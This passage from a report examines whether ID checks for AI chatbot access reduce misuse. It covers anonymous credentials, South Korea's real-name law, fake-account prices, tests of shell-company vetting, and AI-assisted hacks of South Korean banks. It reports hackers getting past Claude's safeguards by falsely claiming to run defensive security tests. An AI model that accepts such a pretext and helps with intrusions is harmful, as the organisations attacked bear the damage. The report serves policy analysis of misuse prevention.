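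Granting access to anyone who can prove they belong to a group, without revealing their name, suits only some restricted capabilities. A credential could prove that its holder is one of a million licensed doctors, but proof that someone is one of 25 people approved to attack a power company's systems would almost identify them. The operator would also still need to know who had authorised the attack. Anthropic already requires members of its cyber programme to let it store their chats, so anonymous requests would not suit that programme well.

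For ordinary chatbot use, a stable pseudonym seems a better compromise than unlinkable requests. Unlinkable requests better protect a user who asks about addiction treatment, but they also hide someone who spreads an attack over a week. An operator could use pseudonyms by default and accept unlinkable requests for its weaker models, much as people can already use some models through Duck.ai.

### Who has to be trusted

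The issuer of an anonymous credential still has to check the user's ID, and it must keep enough information to refuse that user a second credential. Its records could leak, but they wouldn't contain any chats.

A dishonest issuer could sign credentials for people who don't exist. A government that wanted to help its AI companies distil a foreign model could issue credentials to 50,000 invented citizens, and the operator would have no names to check. Operators would therefore have to choose which issuers to accept, and rejecting one country's issuer could exclude everyone who lives there.

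The issuer could also track people by using a different signing key for each of them. Software can prevent this by checking that everyone sees the same public key. Maria has to trust that software with her secret as well. If she collects a token at 9:00 and uses it at 9:01, when few other people are online, the timing might identify her despite the blind signature.

If Maria loses her phone and the issuer gives her a new secret, she gets a new pseudonym and escapes any ban on the old one. If the issuer refuses, she loses access until her credential expires. An issuer could allow one replacement a year, which would give a banned person at most one extra chance in that time.

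Anonymous credentials also don't stop people from lending or selling their access, and might lower the price. In the earlier example, a distiller paid $30 to borrow each verified identity. Someone whose name never reaches the operator has less to fear from being caught and might accept $10, which would cut the cost of 16,000 identities from $480,000 to $160,000.

No frontier operator appears to accept anonymous credentials yet. Anthropic comes closest with its age check, since users of Yoti's app can share only a verified "over 18" attribute. Outside AI, the search engine Kagi uses Privacy Pass to let subscribers search without revealing which account is theirs. Developers have built a demonstration of most of Crapis and Buterin's proposal, but they left out the anonymous rate limits and penalties because these would have made the demonstration slower and more complex.

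Commenters on the proposal disagreed about whether large AI companies would ever adopt it. One thought that customer-identification rules would prevent OpenAI from doing so and that there was no market for it. Another expected smaller, privacy-focused services to adopt it first and hoped competition would eventually force the large companies to follow.

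## Measuring whether verification reduces misuse

The loss of privacy from an ID check is easier to accept if the check reduces misuse, but an operator can't establish that just by counting abusive accounts before and after. Suppose it finds 1,000 in the six months before it introduces a check and 600 in the six months after. Some of the users behind the missing 400 accounts may have been afraid to give their names, and others may have decided that a new account was no longer worth the price. The police may have arrested a few, and the rest may be misusing another company's model instead.

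### Four effects and how to tell them apart

An ID check deters misuse when people who could pass it behave better because the operator knows their name. To measure this effect, an operator could require an ordinary ID check for some users and an equally hard-to-obtain anonymous credential for others. If misuse fell by the same amount in both groups, fear of being named would not explain the drop.

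A check can also raise the cost of each account. The most direct evidence would be a rise in the price sellers charge for a ready-made account after the check begins. If the price rises, people who run many accounts should use fewer of them.

To find out whether verification helps catch offenders, operators and the police would have to count how often a verified name led to the offender and how often it led to someone who had lost or lent the account.

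Finally, misuse can move to other models. An operator can't see this in its own records, so it needs competitors' figures and investigations of real attacks that record which models the attackers used.

### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea ran something close to a national trial of whether identity verification deters misuse. From July 2007, large websites had to verify users' identities before letting them post. Users could still post under a pseudonym, but the site could identify them. The law covered 37 websites at first and 153 from 2009. Online libel carried a prison sentence of up to three years.

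Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, counted posts containing any of 34 swear words on two discussion forums, one that used pseudonyms and one that already displayed real names. They compared the 60 days before and after the law took effect with the same period in 2006.

| Forum and year | Posts with swear words, first 60 days | Posts with swear words, next 60 days |
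|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms, 2007 (law begins) | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Pseudonyms, 2006 (no law) | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real names, 2007 (law begins) | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real names, 2006 (no law) | 6.88% | 5.17% |

Swearing fell by 1.45 percentage points on the pseudonym forum in 2007 and barely changed on the real-name forum, as one would expect if people swear less when someone can trace them. But swearing on the real-name forum had fallen by 1.71 points in 2006, when no law was in force. If a forum can change that much without the law, two forums aren't enough to show that the law caused the 2007 drop.

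The study is still useful because it comes close to isolating deterrence. Most large sites already asked for a national registration number at sign-up, so existing members didn't have to do anything new. The law probably changed how traceable people felt more than how hard it was to post.

Cho and Kim also followed individuals who had sworn in the month before the law. Those who had posted only once that month became less likely to swear again, but the heaviest posters became more likely to. Some of the overall improvement may therefore have come from a change in who was posting. An operator would need to track individual users as well as total misuse, since a check that drives away only casual offenders could look like a success.

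The evidence on lost users is mixed. On the pseudonym forum, average daily posts fell from 462 to 388 in the first three weeks, though the number of people posting didn't fall significantly. Over six months both numbers rose, probably because of political events. *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy on Internet*, a study of the Korean portal Daum, also found a short-term fall in comments.

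South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law in August 2012. *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012) reports that the judges thought fear of punishment discouraged people from voicing dissent under the law. According to Infopackets' *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea*, abusive commenters had moved to foreign news sites, which were exempt. This is compatible with Cho and Kim's results, because swearing can decline on a Korean forum while the same people swear elsewhere.

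The deterrent effect probably carries over to chatbots best for impulsive misuse, such as asking for a cruel message about a classmate. Someone planning a ransomware attack has more to gain and more reason to find another account. Privacy may also weaken the effect. The victim of a public insult can see it and complain, but normally only the operator can see a request to a chatbot. Users who expect nobody to read their conversations may not be deterred by having their names on their accounts.

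### What a fake account costs

Many platforms check new users by texting a code to their phone. Researchers at Cambridge collect daily prices from businesses that sell these verifications to people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) introduced the resulting price index, which covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, verifying an account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia in the year to July 2025, compared with $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID to buy one. Countries also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the price difference comes from the ID rules.

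At these prices, 1,000 verifications cost $4,930 with Japanese phone numbers and $100 with British ones. But a buyer needs Japanese numbers only if the platform requires them. A fake Facebook account registered in Russia can post about an American election, and most readers won't notice where it was registered. An operator that accepts passports from most of the world has the same weakness, because an abuser can recruit people in whichever country they charge least. The cost of a verified chatbot account will therefore tend towards the price in the cheapest country the operator accepts.

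Russia has since banned third parties from registering accounts for others. By September 2025, sellers had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, but sellers in Russia still offered numbers from other countries.

The listed price can also be misleading. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. If buyers pay for failed attempts, a 26-cent verification costs about $1.24 per working account from the first seller and at most 29 cents from the second. Prices also rise with demand. Before national elections, the price of a verification rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. If the price of chatbot accounts rose after an ID check began, the operator would have to rule out other causes, such as the release of a popular new model.

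The index measures the price of text-message codes, which are much easier to supply in bulk than faces and passports, so it doesn't show what a verified account would cost. An operator or an independent group could use the same method to record the prices of verified accounts every day, without buying any, and then check whether they rose in the countries where verification had just begun.

### Testing the people who do the checking

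A rule requiring ID checks has little effect if the people responsible don't carry them out. In an experiment called Global Shell Games, researchers posed as customers to test whether firms do these checks. They emailed firms that set up companies for other people and asked for a shell company, which has no real business and can hide its owner. International rules require these firms to identify the real owner.

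*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the results of two rounds of approaches to firms. In 2010–11 the researchers approached almost 3,800 firms a total of 7,146 times, posing as 21 invented consultants. In 2020–21 they made about 5,400 more approaches.

| Response to the request | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
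| Asked for a certified ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for an ordinary copy of an ID | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no ID | 8.7% | 10.0% |

In the first round, 22% of the firms that replied asked for no ID. A customer would have had to approach 11 firms on average to find one of these. A decade later the average was 10, although governments had tightened the rules in the meantime. The researchers used a different pool of firms each time, so the small decline may not be real, but there is no sign of improvement.

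Offshore financial centres were stricter than rich countries. A customer had to approach more than 25 firms offshore to be offered a company without ID, but only about 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Most firms in the United States never replied, but more than 40% of those that did offered a company without ID.

The researchers also randomly varied the emails, and firms treated risky customers much like safe ones. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) reports that firms were less likely to follow the rules when the customer offered to pay extra, and that mentioning international law had no significant effect. The study counted offers, so some firms might still have asked for ID before completing a sale.

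An AI operator is unlikely to be this lax about checking documents, because it usually sends everyone through the same software. But a banned customer could use an anonymous company to pass a business check, and such a company can cost as little as a few hundred dollars. Applying to several operators also raises the chance of approval. If five operators each wrongly approved 10% of fake companies, and their mistakes were independent, a criminal who applied to all five would have a 41% chance of being approved by at least one.

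The method applies to AI chatbots better than the numbers do. An auditor could test an access programme by sending fake applications in matched pairs, one with warning signs and one without, and comparing the approval rates. If the rates were similar, the reviewers would be collecting documents without using them to judge risk.

### When the account has someone else's name on it

A criminal who can't pass a check can buy, rent or steal an account that someone else has verified. SiliconANGLE reports a similar case from CrowdStrike, an American security company. In May an intruder used a compromised identity to submit the use-case form that a cloud provider requires before giving customers access to its AI models. The intruder then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, and that burst was a much better warning than the form. A use-case form is weaker than an ID check, but an earlier ID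 check on the real customer wouldn't have helped either, because the intruder was using that customer's identity.

Organised groups can also create convincing false identities. CrowdStrike investigated more than 320 incidents in the year to June 2025 in which North Korean operatives fraudulently obtained remote programming jobs, according to Tom's Hardware's *CrowdStrike report details scale of North Korea's use of AI*. The operatives used fake photos, work histories and faces on video calls. An operative hired this way by a security firm might also get one of the firm's approved accounts for a restricted model.

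Anthropic's threat reports describe many cases of misuse. In August 2025 the company reported that a hacker had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to extort at least 17 companies, according to Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025). In a later case, hackers who were probably sponsored by the Chinese state told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were doing defensive tests. They tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded at a few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Automate Cyber-Attacks With AI-Powered Claude Code*.

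Under its present access programme, Anthropic wouldn't accept that claim without evidence. Operators could make threat reports like these much more useful by stating whether each offender had passed an ID check, how long before the misuse, and whether the name was correct. Readers could then work out whether verified accounts were safer than others, if the operator also published how many verified accounts it had.

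### The attacks on South Korean financial firms

Starting in late September 2026, someone stole customer data from several South Korean financial firms. On 7 October, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described servers linked to the campaign. The attacker had broken into a service that brokers use to track loan applications at one bank, and a system for employees' phones at another. Shinhan Bank reported that the breach affected about 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank about 40,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*.

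The attacker's main tool was ARTEX, an open-source Chinese program that automates network security tests. It has no AI model of its own and connects to models such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, as explained in The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*. The attacker connected it mainly to DeepSeek v4.1-flash, probably through a reseller, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*. The attacker also ran Claude Code with other companies' models, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6.

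CrowdStrike learned this because the attacker had left folders on the servers open to the internet. The folders contained ARTEX settings and records of Claude Code sessions. In one session, the user asked for help finding Telegram groups that trade in stolen Korean data. In another, the user asked for a security researcher's CV that presented the campaign's results, and supplied personal details that pointed to a 26-year-old in Guangdong, China.

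CrowdStrike thinks the details probably belong to the attacker but can't prove it. A man who answered the phone number listed among them told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter. The Korea Times' *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims* (2026) reported that 20 firms had been affected by 28 October. Korean authorities had also detected millions of scans from internet addresses classified as North Korean, but warned that addresses alone don't identify an attacker. Nobody has established that one person was behind all 20 incidents.

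An ID check on Claude accounts might have made a small difference. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so a user there would have needed someone else's ID or an account someone else had verified. If the attacker had verified a Claude account in their own name, the record could also have shown whether the details in the CV were real.

But the check wouldn't have stopped the main work. ARTEX was free to download, and if the attacker used a reseller, DeepSeek would have seen only the reseller's account. A check on Claude accounts also might not have covered the sessions in which Claude Code ran on another company's model. If the attacker did put their own age and university into the record of a bank robbery, fear of being named seems a weak deterrent for them.

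*Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) argues that an identity register would have done no better at finding the attacker, who had made no effort to hide. That is fair for this case but a poor guide to attackers in general, because investigators learn most about people who leave their files exposed. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied another attacker whose AI agent accidentally exposed its own home folder to the internet. A verified name might be the only lead to an attacker who doesn't make such mistakes.

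Police can also find offenders by other means. In October, Seoul police announced the arrest of seven people accused of using AI to hack about 90 organisations and steal 8.2 million records. The investigation began in June with a victim's complaint, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*. The alleged ringleader had worked as a security tester, so an operator that asked for proof of security experience might have found his to be genuine.

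### What attackers can use instead

The Korean bank case is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need a verified account with a leading American company. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike thinks this attacker had fairly limited skills and probably couldn't have run the campaign without AI, according to Punto Informatico's *Hacker usa l'AI per attaccare le banche, ma Claude lo tradisce*. The attacker used a DeepSeek model for most of the AI work. The attacker that Unit 42 studied also relied mainly on DeepSeek, together with an open-source agent that looked for weaknesses and tried out attack code from the internet.

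Both attackers used published tools, and the Korean break-ins CrowdStrike described involved services at the edge of the banks' networks. These cases don't show that the same models could find hundreds of unknown flaws in well-protected software, or break into a power grid. Checking who can use the strongest restricted models may therefore still keep important capabilities from attackers, even though checking ordinary chatbot accounts wouldn't.

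Even if a competitor's hosted service introduced ID checks, they wouldn't affect models that people run on their own computers. DeepSeek and Zhipu have published models that anyone can download. Genians, a South Korean security company, found signs that the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky has used or experimented with locally run models.

ARTEX's developer stopped releasing public versions after the Korean attacks, and its page on the code-sharing site GitHub came down, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). People who had already downloaded ARTEX can still use it and pass it on, which limits what withdrawing a tool after an attack can achieve.

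An operator can estimate how much capability an identity check withholds by giving the best downloadable model the same test as its own restricted model. In Anthropic's test of its access tiers, Claude completed 34 of 50 trials under the safeguards applied to an approved red team. If a downloadable model were to complete 20, an attacker who failed Anthropic's vetting would lose 14 of those 34 successes, or about 41%. The operator would have to repeat the comparison whenever someone released a stronger downloadable model.

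### A test that an operator could run

An operator could measure most of these effects by introducing checks in stages. It might start with flagged accounts, then add new sign-ups, and only then consider checking everyone. At each stage, it would compare places that had the check with places that did not have it yet.

To test whether verification reduces misuse, the operator should assign whole countries or regions, rather than individual accounts, to the checked and unchecked groups. If it assigned accounts, an abuser who was asked to verify could open another account that might land in the unchecked group, which would make the check look more effective than it was. The operator could pair regions of similar size and past misuse, then randomly choose which region in each pair gets the check first. Some abusers would still pretend to be elsewhere, so the operator should also watch for a sudden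 rise in misuse in the unchecked regions.

Suppose each group of regions starts with a million active users, and the operator checks flagged accounts in one group. A competitor agrees to share its own count of abusive accounts in the same regions. Before the test, each group had 1,000 abusive accounts at the operator and 500 at the competitor. These are the invented results after six months:

| Result | Regions without the check | Regions with the check |
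|---|---|---|
| Active users | 1,000,000 | 995,000 |
| Abusive accounts | 1,000 | 600 |
| Abusive accounts per 100,000 active users | 100 | about 60 |
| Banned people who came back | 300 | 90 |
| Honest users | 999,000 | 994,400 |
| Cost of the checks, including staff | None | $60,000 |
| Abusive accounts at the competitor | 500 | 740 |

The operator would conclude from its own records that the check had cut misuse per active user by about 40%. It spent $150 for each of the 400 abusive accounts removed and lost 4,600 honest users, or 11.5 for each abusive account.

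The result looks much worse when the competitor's figures are included. The competitor has 240 more abusive accounts in the regions with the check, so the two companies together have only 160 fewer. The cost rises to $375 for each abusive account eliminated across the two companies, and almost 29 honest users are lost for each one. Even 160 may be too high, because neither company can count people who switched to running a model on their own computer.

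The operator should also find out where honest users who left the service have gone. Some may have moved to foreign or open-weight tools, as the Cato Institute expects security researchers and journalists to do. A short survey of people who abandoned the identity check could help the operator estimate how many had no suitable document and how many chose not to show one.

ID checks help an operator recognise people who return after a ban, so its count of repeat offenders could rise even as fewer of them came back. To avoid this, the operator should count returning offenders in both groups using only information available for both, such as payment cards and devices. One large campaign could also account for most of the difference between the groups. If a single reseller ran 300 of the 1,000 accounts in the unchecked regions, the difference without that reseller would be 100 accounts instead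 of 400. The operator should report the number of separate campaigns as well as the number of accounts.

It is harder to tell whether abusers have stopped or just learned to avoid the software that flags them. Reviewers could read a random sample of accounts, but misuse is so rare in this example that they would need to read about 78,000 from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Using complaints from victims as a cross-check would take less work, and complaints don't depend on the operator's software.

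The operator should decide in advance what result would justify keeping the check. Stelling and colleagues use the term "key control indicator" for a measurable sign that a safeguard works, and recommend that companies set a threshold for each one. The twelve companies they reviewed had a median score of only 21% for their plans to reduce risk. The operator might promise to extend the check only if it removed at least 200 abusive accounts from the two services combined and the operator lost fewer than 20 honest users per account removed. In this example, the check removed 160 accounts and the operator lost almost 29 honest users per account, so it would have to improve the check or drop it.
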